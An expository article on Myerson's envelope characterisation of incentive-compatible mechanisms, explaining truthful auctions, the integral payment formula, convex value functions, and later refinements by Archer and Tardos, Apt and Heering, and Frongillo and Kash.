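# Myerson's envelope characterisation of incentive-compatible mechanisms, and the role of value functions that are maxima of affine functions

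## Private information, truthful mechanisms and the value function

Mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, studies how to choose rules for a collective decision, such as who gets a good and who pays for it, when the people affected know things that the designer does not. One of its central results comes from Roger Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), which considers bidders whose private information is a single number, the value each puts on the object for sale. The result is that selling rules leave bidders no reason to misstate that number if and only if a higher report never lowers the chance of winning and the payments follow a particular integral formula. Economists call it an envelope formula because it describes the upper edge, or envelope, of a family of straight lines, one for each report a bidder might make.

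### Why a seller cannot simply ask

In Myerson's model, a seller has one object and does not know what any of several possible buyers would pay for it. The seller may be uncertain about taste (how much a buyer enjoys looking at a painting) or about quality (a buyer may know whether the painting is an old master or a copy). The model allows a limited amount of uncertainty about quality. The argument is simpler when the uncertainty is only about taste, because learning a rival's value then gives a buyer no reason to revise their own.

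Suppose the seller asks a buyer what the painting is worth and then charges that amount. A buyer who values it at 70 gains nothing by answering honestly, but gains 30 by saying 40 if the seller still sells. Charging less than the reported value does not necessarily remove the incentive to lie. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) works through a trade between one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 100 or 20 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two.

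A seller whose true value is 0 meets a buyer with value 20 half the time and a buyer with value 100 otherwise. If both sides are honest, the seller sells to the first at 10 and to the second at 50, for an expected profit of 30. If the seller claims a value of 80, only the second trade happens, at a price of 90, and the expected profit rises to 45. The fair-looking plan fails because the seller does better by lying.

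The mediator can remove the incentive to lie by changing the rule for cases where only one side is eager to trade (a seller at 0 or a buyer at 100). The price becomes the reluctant side's own value, and the trade goes ahead with probability 5/6 instead of for certain. Two eager traders still trade at 50. An eager seller now expects 33.33 whether honest or lying, so honesty is a best choice, though no better than lying. Under this rule, there is a one in twelve chance that a trade which would have benefited both sides does not happen.

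### Types, mechanisms and incentive compatibility

A participant's *type*, written t, is what the participant knows and the designer does not. In Myerson's auction, t is the bidder's value for the object, a number between a lowest and a highest possible value. The seller knows the probability distribution of each bidder's value, and these values are statistically independent.

In a *direct mechanism* each participant reports a type, true or false, and a rule announced in advance turns the reports into an allocation x and a payment p for each participant. The part of the mechanism that determines x is the *allocation rule*. With a single object for sale, x is the probability of getting it; in other settings it may be a quantity or a quality. The payment may fall due even if the bidder loses. (Myerson's own paper has the letters the other way round, with p for the probability of winning and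 x for the payment.)

A participant of type t who ends up with the pair (x, p) has the payoff

t·x − p.

A bidder with a value of 70 who pays 20 for an even chance of the painting has an expected payoff of 15. Preferences are *quasilinear* when payoff is the value of the allocation minus the payment, as it is here. *Preliminary notes on auction design* (kcb, 2008), an expository note signed only with initials, points out that this formula contains two kinds of risk neutrality, one towards the chance of winning and one towards money. When it comes to money, a bidder therefore cares only about the average payment, so the seller gains nothing by randomising it.

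Bidders can also choose not to take part, in which case they get nothing and pay nothing. The *participation constraint* requires that every type expect a payoff of at least zero from taking part.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no participant gains by misreporting. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the notion in 1972, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's prize, distinguishes two versions of it. In the dominant-strategy version, truth-telling must be best whatever the others report. Write x(s, r) and p(s, r) for what a participant receives and pays after reporting s when the others report r. The condition is

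t·x(t, r) − p(t, r) ≥ t·x(s, r) − p(s, r) for every true type t, every false report s and every r.

The second-price auction is incentive compatible. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they win. A bidder who bids their true value therefore wins exactly when the item is worth the price to them.

In the Bayesian version, the inequality need hold only on average over the others' types, assuming they report honestly. Any mechanism that passes the first test also passes this one, since an average of true inequalities is true. The converse fails. In the repaired trading plan, for example, honesty depends on the two traders reporting separately. If the eager seller learned before reporting that the buyer was also eager, claiming a value of 80 would bring in 5/6 of 80, about 67, compared with 50 for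 telling the truth.

### The revelation principle

Few real institutions ask people for their types and assume the answers are true. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so anyone who hopes to gain must bid less than their full value. The auction is therefore not truthful, although the lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* class it as a direct mechanism because bids and values range over the same numbers. A theory confined to truthful direct mechanisms might therefore seem to leave out most of what sellers do.

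An example from Shah's lecture slides suggests why it does not. Two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one always bids half their value, the other, whose value is t, wins with probability 2b by bidding b (up to one half) and earns 2b(t − b) on average, which is largest at b = t/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to bid half their value, since neither can do better given what the other does. Now suppose the auctioneer does the halving, so that bidders report their values and the one with the higher report wins and pays half of it. If both report truthfully, the winner and the price are the same as before, and reporting truthfully is now an equilibrium.

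The *revelation principle* generalises this trick. Take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, and let m(t) be the message type t sends in that equilibrium. Build a direct mechanism in which reporting s leads to whatever m(s) led to in the original. If type t could gain by reporting s, it could have gained in the original mechanism by sending m(s) instead of m(t), so m(t) would not have been an equilibrium message. Myerson describes this as the bidder having had a reason for "lying to himself" in the original mechanism. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the direct mechanism.

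Allan Gibbard stated the revelation principle for dominant strategies in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium later in the decade. It lets a theorist search for the best mechanism among truthful direct ones only, even if the chosen mechanism will be run in a different form. It does not guarantee that participants will play the truthful equilibrium when there are other equilibria. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences treats that problem as a separate subject, implementation theory.

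### One participant facing a menu

Once the other bidders' reports are fixed, each report s that a bidder might make leads to one pair (x(s), p(s)), and the set of these pairs is the bidder's *menu*. In a second-price auction where the highest rival bid is r, the menu has two entries: lose and pay nothing, or win and pay r. Reporting a type means picking an entry from the menu. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility means that, whatever the others report, no entry is better for a bidder than the one for their true type.

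The Bayesian version averages over the others' types instead of fixing them, so x(s) and p(s) are the expected allocation and expected payment after a report of s. In the auction with halved prices, a bidder who reports s beats the rival with probability s and pays s/2 after winning, so the menu is all pairs (s, s²/2) for s between 0 and 1. Every type faces the same menu only because the values are independent. If they were positively correlated, a bidder with a high value would expect stronger rivals than a bidder with a low value, and the same report would give the two bidders different probabilities of winning.

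Either way the problem now concerns one person, one menu and one unknown number t. The *value function* U gives the best payoff that each type can get from the menu:

U(t) = the maximum over all reports s of t·x(s) − p(s).

In a truthful mechanism the honest report achieves the maximum, so U(t) = t·x(t) − p(t). Another common name for U is indirect utility.

### The shape of the value function

A function is *affine* if its graph is a straight line, which need not pass through the origin. For a fixed report s, x(s) and p(s) are constants, so the payoff t·x(s) − p(s) is an affine function of the type t, with slope x(s) and vertical intercept −p(s).

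A seller offers a buyer three options: no painting at no charge, a 50% chance of the painting for 10, or the painting for certain at 40. If the buyer values the painting at v, between 0 and 100, the expected payoffs are 0, v/2 − 10 and v − 40. Each is a straight line when plotted against v, and the buyer chooses the option whose line is highest. The buyer's payoff U(v) therefore follows the first line up to v = 20, the second from 20 to 60, and the third from 60 to 100, where it reaches 60. Its graph bends upwards at 20 and 60.

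A function is *convex* if the straight segment joining any two points of its graph never goes below the graph. The bent wire is convex. For example, at the value 60, the segment from the first bend (height 0) to the right-hand end (height 60) has height 30, while the wire has height 20.

A *subgradient* of a convex function at a point is the slope of a line that touches the graph there and lies nowhere above it. In symbols, k is a subgradient of U at s if U(t) ≥ U(s) + k(t − s) for every t. At a value of 40, the only such line is the second entry's, so the only subgradient is 1/2, which is also the chance of winning that this buyer has chosen. At a value of 60, where the graph bends, every slope from 1/2 to 1 is a subgradient, and the buyer is indifferent between the even chance and the certain purchase.

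The value function can also be smooth. The menu of pairs (s, s²/2) gives one line for every s, and the maximum of these lines at each t is U(t) = t²/2. The line for report s has slope s and touches the curve only at t = s.

### From income tax to auctions

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences dates mechanism design from Hurwicz's papers of 1960 and 1972, while Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, starts its history with an income tax problem. Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, treated a tax schedule as what economists would now call a menu. The government fixes how much a person may consume after supplying a given amount of labour, and people of different skill each choose their best point on the schedule. Mirrlees derived an equation for how a worker's best attainable utility changes with skill, and showed that, under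 a condition on preferences, more skilled workers never supply less labour. The paper assumes, as a simplification, that the State has perfect information about individuals, but the problem resembles one of private information because the tax depends on income alone. Spence (1974), in *Competitive and optimal responses to signals*, continued work begun the year before on costly signals, such as education that a worker acquires to convince employers of their ability. Such signals separate able workers from others only if education costs the able sufficiently less, an assumption that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) links closely to Mirrlees's condition. Economists now call the shared idea *single crossing*, which means that higher types are always willing to pay more than lower types for a larger allocation. Riley (2001), in *Silver Signals*,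 a survey of this literature, adds that the strong links between its founding papers went partly unrecognised long after their publication. Myerson's auction paper followed in 1981, with payoffs of the form t·x − p, for which single crossing holds automatically. Jean-Charles Rochet's *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) then extended the characterisation to types with several components, for which monotonicity alone is not enough.

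Myerson proves the characterisation by comparing pairs of types and then integrating, without explicitly using convexity. Later expositions by kcb and Rochet present the same result as a fact about convex functions and their subgradients. The two versions agree when the type is a single number and the payoff is t·x − p, but they suggest different generalisations to cases where payoffs are nonlinear in the type, the type has many components, or money enters the payoff in some other way. The question is therefore what the proof needs from the value function.

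## Myerson's proof for one-parameter types

The characterisation is the second of three lemmas in Myerson's auction paper. It concerns *feasible* mechanisms, meaning those that are incentive compatible, satisfy the participation constraint and never promise more than one object. Take one bidder, whose value lies between a lowest possible value a and a highest possible value b. Let Q(s) be the bidder's chance of winning after reporting s, averaged over the other bidders' types, and let P(s) be the average payment. Lemma 2 says that a mechanism is feasible if and only if, for every bidder,

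- Q never falls, so that Q(s) ≤ Q(t) whenever s ≤ t;
- U(t) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵗ Q(z) dz for every type t;
- U(a) ≥ 0;

and the bidders' chances of winning are never negative and never add up to more than one. That last requirement is part of the definition of feasibility, so the proof simply carries it along. The work lies in the first two conditions, which together replace a separate inequality for every pair of a true type and a false report.

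### Truth-telling as one inequality

A bidder of type t who reports s gets t·Q(s) − P(s) on average. An honest bidder of type s gets the same chance of winning at the same expected price, which comes to U(s) = s·Q(s) − P(s). The two payoffs differ only because the two bidders value the object differently:

t·Q(s) − P(s) = U(s) + (t − s)·Q(s).

Honesty is therefore best for type t exactly when

U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)·Q(s) for every report s.

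In the auction where the winner pays half of their report, for example, an honest bidder with value 0.6 expects a payoff of 0.18. A bidder with value 0.7 who reports 0.6 expects 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, but would expect 0.245 from reporting honestly.

Because payoffs are affine in the type, moving the true type from s to t while holding the report at s changes the payoff by (t − s)Q(s). Incentive compatibility then gives U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)Q(s) for every t, so Q(s) is a subgradient of U at s. The rest of the proof uses only this inequality.

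### From the inequality to monotonicity and the integral

The inequality holds for every pair of types, so it also holds with s and t exchanged: U(s) ≥ U(t) + (s − t)·Q(t). Putting the two versions together gives

(t − s)·Q(s) ≤ U(t) − U(s) ≤ (t − s)·Q(t).

If t > s, dividing the two outer terms by t − s gives Q(s) ≤ Q(t), the first condition of the lemma. If this condition failed, some bidder would misreport. Suppose a bidder with value 60 wins with probability 1/2 and a bidder with value 70 wins with probability 1/4. The extra 1/4 chance of winning is worth 15 to the first bidder, so the extra charge for it cannot exceed 15. But it is worth 17.5 to the second bidder, who would therefore report 60.

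For the integral, Myerson takes two types that lie a small distance δ apart. The double inequality becomes

Q(s)·δ ≤ U(s + δ) − U(s) ≤ Q(s + δ)·δ.

We cut the interval from a to t into n steps of equal width δ and add up these inequalities over the steps. The middle terms telescope to U(t) − U(a). The terms on the left add up to the area of rectangles that fit under the graph of Q, and the terms on the right add up to the area of rectangles that cover the region under it. The two sums share all their terms except Q(a)·δ on the left and Q(t)·δ on the right, so they differ by (Q(t) − Q(a))·δ, which is at most δ because Q is a probability. As δ shrinks to zero, both sums approach the area under Q from a to t, so U(t) − U(a), which lies between them, must equal that area.

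In the auction with halved prices, where Q(t) = t, using ten steps bounds U(1) − U(0) between 0.45 and 0.55, and using a hundred steps bounds it between 0.495 and 0.505. Both bounds converge to 1/2, which agrees with the formula U(t) = t²/2 found earlier.

Myerson covers the summation in one sentence, noting that an increasing Q is Riemann integrable, so the total areas of the two rows of rectangles converge to the same value. The proof does not use a derivative of Q. The allocation rule can have jumps, even infinitely many, because the gap between the two sums depends only on the total rise of Q and the width of the steps.

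### The converse

Suppose now that Q never falls and that U follows the integral formula. If s is below t, then

U(t) = U(s) + ∫ₛᵗ Q(z) dz ≥ U(s) + (t − s)·Q(s),

because Q is at least Q(s) everywhere between s and t. If s is above t, then U(t) equals U(s) minus the area under Q between t and s. Q is at most Q(s) on that stretch, so the area is at most (s − t)·Q(s), and once again U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)·Q(s). This is the truth-telling inequality for every pair of types. Participation follows as well, since U starts at or above zero and Q, being a probability, is never negative.

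The converse needs both conditions. If only the integral formula holds, Q could decrease on some interval, which would reverse one of the comparisons. Monotonicity alone does not restrict payments, so the seller could charge so much for a high report that everyone reports low.

### What the bidder pays

Since U(t) = t·Q(t) − P(t), the integral formula can be solved for the payment:

P(t) = t·Q(t) − ∫ₐᵗ Q(z) dz − U(a).

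The formula can be shown as areas on a graph of Q, with types on the horizontal axis and the chance of winning on the vertical axis. The product t·Q(t) is the area of the rectangle with opposite corners at the origin and (t, Q(t)). The part of the rectangle under the curve, from a to t, is what the bidder keeps beyond U(a). If U(a) is zero, the rest of the rectangle is the payment. Brown University's lecture notes *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) show the payment as the area to the left of the curve when the lowest type pays nothing.

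The lemma determines only the average payment for each report. In the auction with halved prices, type t pays t²/2 on average. In a second-price auction with the same two bidders, type t also wins with probability t and then pays the rival's value, which averages t/2, so the average payment is again t²/2. The payments are equal because the two auctions have the same Q and U(a), which is an instance of revenue equivalence.

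### Holding the other reports fixed

Nothing in the proof depends on averaging over the other bidders. Hold their reports at r, replace Q(s) by x(s, r) and P(s) by p(s, r), and the same lines show that truth-telling is a dominant strategy if and only if x(·, r) never falls, for every r, and

p(t, r) = t·x(t, r) − ∫ₐᵗ x(z, r) dz − U(a, r).

The last term, the payoff of the lowest type, may now vary with r. A bidder cannot influence it, so it does not affect the incentive to be honest.

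Monotonicity at every rival report r is stronger than monotonicity on average. Suppose r is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A bidder wins by reporting less than 1/2 if r is below 0.4, and by reporting at least 1/2 otherwise. The average chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when the bidder's report reaches 1/2, so some payments make honesty optimal on average. But when r is below 0.4, a higher report can turn a win into a loss, so no payments can make honesty a dominant strategy.

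Whether suitable payments exist depends only on the allocation rule, so one can test the rule without looking at payments. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (2026) does this, starting from the equivalence between truthfulness and monotonicity in each player's own report.

The second-price auction is the simplest application. If the highest rival bid is r, then x is 0 for reports below r and 1 for reports above it. A bidder with t above r therefore pays t − (t − r) = r, while a loser pays nothing. The price r is the *critical bid*, the point at which losing turns into winning. *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (2026), which studies blockchain transaction fees, gives the general result that if a bidder either wins or loses outright and pays nothing when reporting zero, the winner pays the lowest report that would still have won.

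A rule with a lottery in the middle works in much the same way. Let values lie between 0 and 1. A report below 0.2 brings nothing, a report from 0.2 up to 0.6 brings a chance of 1/2, and a report of 0.6 or more brings the object for certain. Suppose the lowest type pays nothing. Then:

- For a type of 0.3, the rectangle has area 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15 and the area under the curve is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, so the payment is 0.1.
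- For a type of 0.8, the rectangle has area 0.8 and the area under the curve is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the payment is 0.4.

Every type in the middle range pays 0.1 and every type in the top range pays 0.4. These payments can also be calculated from the jumps in the allocation. The allocation rises by 1/2 at a value of 0.2, which adds 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 to the payment, and by another 1/2 at 0.6, which adds 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* writes this version of the formula as ∫ z dx(z), which weights each rise in the allocation by the type at which it occurs.

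No other prices would work. If the even chance cost 0.12, a bidder with value 0.21 would expect to lose money by telling the truth and would report zero instead. If it cost 0.08, a bidder with value 0.19 would gain by claiming 0.2. The even chance must cost 0.1 because there are types arbitrarily close to 0.2 on both sides.

When only a few values are possible, the prices have some slack. Suppose the only possible values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with chances of 0, 1/2 and 1. The price of the even chance can then be anything from 0.05 to 0.25, as long as the price of the certain purchase fits with it. What remains true is a pair of bounds, which hold for any two types s and t:

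s·(x(t) − x(s)) ≤ p(t) − p(s) ≤ t·(x(t) − x(s)).

The left-hand bound keeps type s from reporting t, and the right-hand bound keeps type t from reporting s. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025) states Myerson's lemma with this "payment sandwich" in place of the integral, so that the result covers both discrete and continuous values.

### When other bidders' information matters

Myerson's model allows for additive uncertainty about the object's quality. A bidder's type t is their own estimate of the object's value. If they learned that another bidder's estimate was r, their valuation would change from t to t + e(r), where e is a known function. With several rivals, the valuation would include one such term for each.

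If the others are honest, a bidder of type t who reports s now gets

t·Q(s) + (the average of e(r)·x(s, r)) − P(s).

The new term depends on the report but not on the bidder's own type. It acts like a discount or surcharge on the payment, and the payoff is still a straight line in t with slope Q(s). The inequality U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)·Q(s) therefore holds as before, and so does everything that follows from it. (Readers checking the original should know that the printed proof cites equation 2.8, the seller's valuation, at this point, when it uses equation 2.7, the bidder's.)

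If the rival's information multiplied the bidder's estimate instead of adding to it, as in a valuation of t·(1 + r/100), the payoff would still be affine in t, but its slope would be the average of (1 + r/100)·x(s, r). The monotonicity condition and the integral would then apply to that average instead of to Q.

In the payment formula, t + e(r) replaces t in the first term. Myerson shows that in the resulting auctions the winner pays what the object would have been worth to them if their estimate had been the lowest that could win. Suppose estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the higher of two reports wins, and e(r) = (r − 50)/2. A bidder with an estimate of 70 facing an honest rival with an estimate of 60 values the object at 75, pays 65 and gains 10. The bidder would also gain 10 in an ordinary second-price auction, where they would value the object at 70 and pay 60.

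However, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose the rival's true estimate is 30 but the rival reports 60. The object is then worth only 60 to the first bidder, who wins by telling the truth but pays 65. The seller must also know the function e. Myerson warns that errors in e may give bidders a reason to lie, whereas errors about the probability distribution of estimates do not, because the distribution does not appear in the payment formula.

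### A gap in the computer-science version

Computer scientists applied the result to problems in which participants do work instead of buying goods. Archer and Tardos (2001), in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, consider agents who each have a private cost t per unit of work. An agent who receives w units of work and a payment p earns a profit of p − t·w. The signs are reversed compared with an auction, so the workload must not rise as the reported cost rises, and the payment for a report t is a constant plus t·w(t) − ∫₀ᵗ w(z) dz.

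Archer and Tardos's main application is assigning jobs to machines whose speeds only the owners know, so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Standard approximation algorithms for this problem do not keep workloads monotone, so no payments can make them truthful. Archer and Tardos give a randomised method that is monotone and produces a schedule at most three times as long as the shortest possible one.

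Archer and Tardos claim that truthfulness requires monotonicity, that every monotone rule has truthful payments, and that those payments are unique up to a constant. In *Characterization of incentive compatible single-parameter mechanisms revisited*, Apt and Heering (2022) accept all three claims but argue that Archer and Tardos did not properly establish uniqueness. Archer and Tardos derive the payment formula for smooth functions. In auction notation, an honest report can be optimal only if p′(t) = t·x′(t), and integrating by parts then gives the formula. For rules that are not smooth, they say only that "essentially the same reasoning" applies.

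The three-step rule shows why it does not. Its graph is flat except at two points, so x′ is zero everywhere else and ∫ z·x′(z) dz is zero. Taken literally, the calculation would give every type the same payment, but the correct payments are 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Apt and Heering make the same point with a rule that has a single jump at 1/2. They add that ruling out jumps is not enough, because the Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 but has derivative zero almost everywhere (outside a set of total length zero).

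Apt and Heering find a similar difficulty in a 2007 textbook chapter, where Nisan reasons that a monotone function is differentiable almost everywhere and that this suffices because the next step is to integrate. The same reasoning appears in Brown University's 2025 notes on the payment formula, which first equate ∫ z·x′(z) dz with the change in the payment and then integrate by parts. For the three-step rule, both steps give false equalities, as each sets 0 equal to 0.4 for the highest type. The errors cancel, so the final formula is correct.

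To repair the proof, Apt and Heering avoid integrals and compare two payment rules that both make the same allocation rule truthful. Let D(t) be the difference between the two payments at type t. For types s < t, both payment changes must lie within the payment sandwich, whose bounds are (t − s)·(x(t) − x(s)) apart. Therefore

|D(t) − D(s)| ≤ (t − s)·(x(t) − x(s)).

It follows that D is continuous, even where x jumps. Dividing by t − s shows that D has a slope of zero wherever x is continuous. If x has only finitely many jumps in any bounded interval, D is constant between jumps and, because it is continuous, constant throughout. But a monotone rule can jump at every rational number, which leaves no intervals between the jumps. For this case Apt and Heering use a theorem proved by Goldowski and Tonelli around 1930, which states that a continuous function is nondecreasing if it has a derivative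 at all but countably many points and that derivative is at least zero almost everywhere. Applying the theorem to D and −D shows that D is constant.

A shorter way to finish uses Myerson's device of cutting the interval into steps. We divide the interval from s to t into n equal parts and apply the bound on D to each. The increases in x add up to x(t) − x(s), so D changes by at most (t − s)·(x(t) − x(s))/n in total. This holds for every n, so D does not change.

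Myerson's proof does not have the gap, because it adds up changes in U without differentiating. *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) credits that proof with the step from the payment sandwich to unique payments. Archer's doctoral thesis, *Mechanisms for Discrete Optimization with Rational Agents* (2004), also dealt with the problem well before Apt and Heering wrote. It proves uniqueness for arbitrary workloads by interpreting the truth-telling inequality to mean that U is convex. A convex function can be recovered by integrating its derivative, even if it has corners, and the payment formula follows in a few lines.

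## Why the value function is a maximum of affine functions, and what follows from it

Myerson's proof compares types two at a time and sums the differences. A second proof represents the whole menu as a set of straight lines, and the rest follows from convex analysis, the study of convex functions and sets.

### The proof by tangents

Each report s gives the bidder a payoff line with slope x(s) and vertical intercept −p(s), and U(t) is the height of the highest line at t.

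The pointwise maximum of any set of lines is a convex function. Take two types s and t, and let m be the type halfway between them. The line that m chooses has height U(m) at m, which is the average of the line's heights at s and t. Those heights are at most U(s) and U(t), because U is the maximum over all the lines. So U(m) is at most the average of U(s) and U(t). The same argument with a weighted average covers every other point between s and t.

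In a truthful mechanism, type s chooses the line for report s, so the line's slope x(s) is a subgradient of U at s. From this, kcb derives both conditions of Myerson's lemma using standard facts about convex functions. The subgradients of a convex function never decrease as s increases, so x never decreases. A convex function is also the integral of its slopes, which gives the integral formula.

Conversely, any convex function U that is at least zero at the lowest type and has slopes between 0 and 1 gives a mechanism in which honest reporting is optimal. For each report s, let x(s) be the slope of a line that touches U at s from below, and let the payment be p(s) = s·x(s) − U(s), so that the line crosses the vertical axis at −p(s). A bidder of type t who reports s gets the height of this line at t, which is at most U(t), the payoff from an honest report. For example, U(t) = t²/2 gives back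 the auction with halved prices.

Truthful mechanisms for one bidder are therefore equivalent to convex functions with feasible slopes, except that a mechanism also specifies which slope to use at each corner. A convex function of one variable has at most countably many corners, so if types have a continuous distribution, this choice affects the bidder with probability zero. With several bidders, the chances of winning must also add up to at most one.

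kcb separates two parts of this result. Where U has a derivative, x(t) must equal it, and this is a local constraint, since it only rules out gains from slight misreports. Convexity rules out gains from large ones. Suppose types lie between 0 and 1 and a seller uses the falling rule x(t) = 1 − t with payments that make U(t) = t − t²/2. The slope of U is 1 − t, as the local constraint requires, but U is concave. A bidder of type 0.5 gets 0.375 from the truth and 0.5 from reporting either 0 or 1. In fact, the truth is the worst report this bidder can make.

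### The three-step rule as three lines

The earlier rule with a lottery in the middle, where the chance of winning rises to 1/2 at a report of 0.2 and to 1 at 0.6, has a menu of three lines:

0, 0.5t − 0.1 and t − 0.4.

The first line is highest up to t = 0.2, the second from t = 0.2 to t = 0.6, and the third from t = 0.6 to t = 1. U is 0.2 at t = 0.6 and 0.6 at t = 1. The prices of 0.1 and 0.4, calculated earlier as areas, are how far below zero the second and third lines cross the vertical axis.

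The allocation rule fixes the slopes and the positions of the corners, which together determine the prices. A line of slope 1/2 that meets the horizontal axis at 0.2 must have intercept −0.1, and a line of slope 1 that meets the first line at 0.6 must have intercept −0.4.

The picture also shows why the price of the even chance could vary when only the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were possible. The value function must have slope 0 at 0.1 and slope 1/2 at 0.5, but the corner may lie anywhere between those two values, and the price is half the value at which it lies.

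U also gives prices for items that are not on the menu. Suppose the seller wants to add a 3/4 chance of the object without making any type better off. The price must be at least t·(3/4) − U(t) for every t, and this expression is largest at t = 0.6, where it equals 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. The largest value of t·x − U(t) over all t, as a function of x, is the *convex conjugate* of U. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, show that this function is the mechanism's price list. They add that a posted price list can offer more items than the corresponding direct mechanism. Here, a buyer with a value of exactly 0.6 could buy the 3/4 chance for 0.25 and still get a payoff of 0.2, although no report to the three-step rule leads to that item.

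### What affinity supplies

Straight payoff lines enter the argument in four places. Payoffs of other kinds may keep some of these properties and lose others:

- U is convex, because it is the highest of a set of lines.
- Two numbers are enough to work out what any type gains from reporting s. They are U(s) and the slope x(s), which give U(s) + (t − s)·x(s).
- A monotone allocation and the integral formula are together sufficient for truth-telling.
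- The possible value functions form a convex set, since the average of two convex functions with slopes between 0 and 1 is another such function.

The integral formula is not on this list because it does not require values to be affine in the type. Let v(x, t) be the value of allocation x to type t, and suppose it changes smoothly with t. The two-sided comparison in Myerson's proof still works. As the type rises slightly from s to t, U rises by at least as much as the value of s's allocation does, and by at most as much as the value of t's allocation does. Under mild conditions, U therefore changes at the same rate as v does when the type changes and the allocation is held fixed at the truthful one. Berger, Müller and Naeemi (2014), in *Characterizing implementable allocation rules in multi-dimensional environments*, credit this formula to Milgrom and Segal for values that are differentiable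 in the type, and to Krishna and Maenner for values that are convex in it.

The equivalence between truthful mechanisms and convex functions requires payoffs to be affine in the type. Suppose a painting is worth √t to type t, with t between 0 and 1, and costs 1/2. Types above 1/4 buy it and get a payoff of √t − 1/2. The integral formula still holds. The direct effect of the type on the payoff is 1/(2√t), and its integral from 1/4 to 1 is 1/2, which is the payoff of type 1. But U is not convex, because √t − 1/2 is strictly concave in t.

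The problem in this example comes only from the scale used to measure the type. If the type is instead r = √t, the buyer's payoff is r − 1/2, and U is again the maximum of two affine functions.

### Payoffs that are convex in the type

If every payoff curve is convex in t but not straight, U is still convex, since the maximum of convex functions is convex. The converse fails. Suppose an allocation x, between 0 and 1, is worth x·t² to type t, and types lie between 1 and 2. Consider U(t) = 2(t − 1), which is a straight line and therefore convex. The direct effect of the type is 2t·x(t), so U has the required slope of 2 if x(t) = 1/t, which is feasible for every type.

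The payment that produces this U is 2 − t, so type 1 gets the object for certain and pays 1, while type 2 gets it with probability 1/2 and pays nothing. Type 2 expects a payoff of 2 from reporting truthfully. By claiming to be type 1, type 2 would pay 1 for an object worth 4 and get a payoff of 3. So no truthful mechanism produces U, even though U is convex and its slopes are feasible.

When payoffs are affine in type, a line that touches U from below at s is the payoff of some item on the menu, and it never rises above U. A curved payoff can touch U and then bend above it. In the last example, the payoff from type 1's item is t² − 1, which touches U at t = 1 and then rises above it. Ruling out lies therefore requires checking the whole curve.

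Frongillo and Kash observe that convex payoffs still have a characterisation, in which each report's payoff curve must touch U at that report and lie nowhere above it. They call it "vacuous", since it only restates truth-telling. The affine version has the same form, but there the slope determines the whole line, and convex analysis has many results about slopes. Berger, Müller and Naeemi (2009), in *Characterizing Incentive Compatibility for Convex Valuations*, went further with values that are convex in the type, but their result needs a condition on the allocation rule besides monotonicity.

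### Whether the possible value functions form a convex set

The fourth property matters when a seller looks for the best mechanism, because it lets the seller move gradually from one value function towards a better one without passing through functions that no mechanism can produce. Figalli, Kim and McCann (2009), in *When is multidimensional screening a convex program?*, study this for a seller of products such as cars, where each buyer gets one product for certain. They allow general payoff curves and find that the attainable value functions usually do not form a convex set.

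An example from a family of payoffs that they discuss shows how this happens. Let a quantity y between 0 and 1 be worth ty − t²y²/4 to type t, also between 0 and 1. One seller gives everyone nothing, so U(t) = 0. Another gives everyone one unit for free, so U(t) = t − t²/4. Both mechanisms are trivially truthful. To produce the average of the two value functions, a seller would have to give 0.5 to type 0 and only 0.29 to type 1. No truthful mechanism can do this, because higher types gain more from extra quantity here and so must receive at least as much as lower types.

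Under some regularity conditions, Figalli and colleagues show that the set is convex exactly when the payoff has non-negative cross-curvature, a condition on the sign of a certain fourth derivative. For payoffs of the form t·x the cross-curvature is zero everywhere, so Myerson's case only just meets the condition, and an arbitrarily small change in the payoff can destroy convexity. *Convexity and multi-dimensional screening for spaces with different dimensions* (2011) extends the theorem to types and products with different numbers of dimensions, but it needs a condition so strong that the problem reduces to one in which the numbers are equal.

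If the seller can randomise, the set of value functions is convex whether or not payoffs are affine in the buyer's type. The seller can toss a coin after hearing the report and then apply one of two truthful mechanisms. A risk-neutral buyer gets the average of the two payoffs, so honesty remains optimal. Affine payoffs still make the set easy to describe.

### Types as lists of values

Rescaling the type made √t affine because the object's value depended on the type through a single function. Rescaling does not help if one object is worth t and another is worth t², since no change of scale makes both affine. Frongillo and Kash argue that assuming affine values nevertheless loses no generality. Following Archer and Kleinberg, they let the type be the complete list of what a person would pay for each outcome.

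If t is such a list and t(o) is its entry for outcome o, the payoff from getting o and paying p is t(o) − p. This is affine in t however complicated the person's tastes are, because reading one entry from a list is linear. For example, the entry for o in the sum of two lists is the sum of their entries for o. For a lottery, a weighted average of entries replaces t(o), and this is also linear in t.

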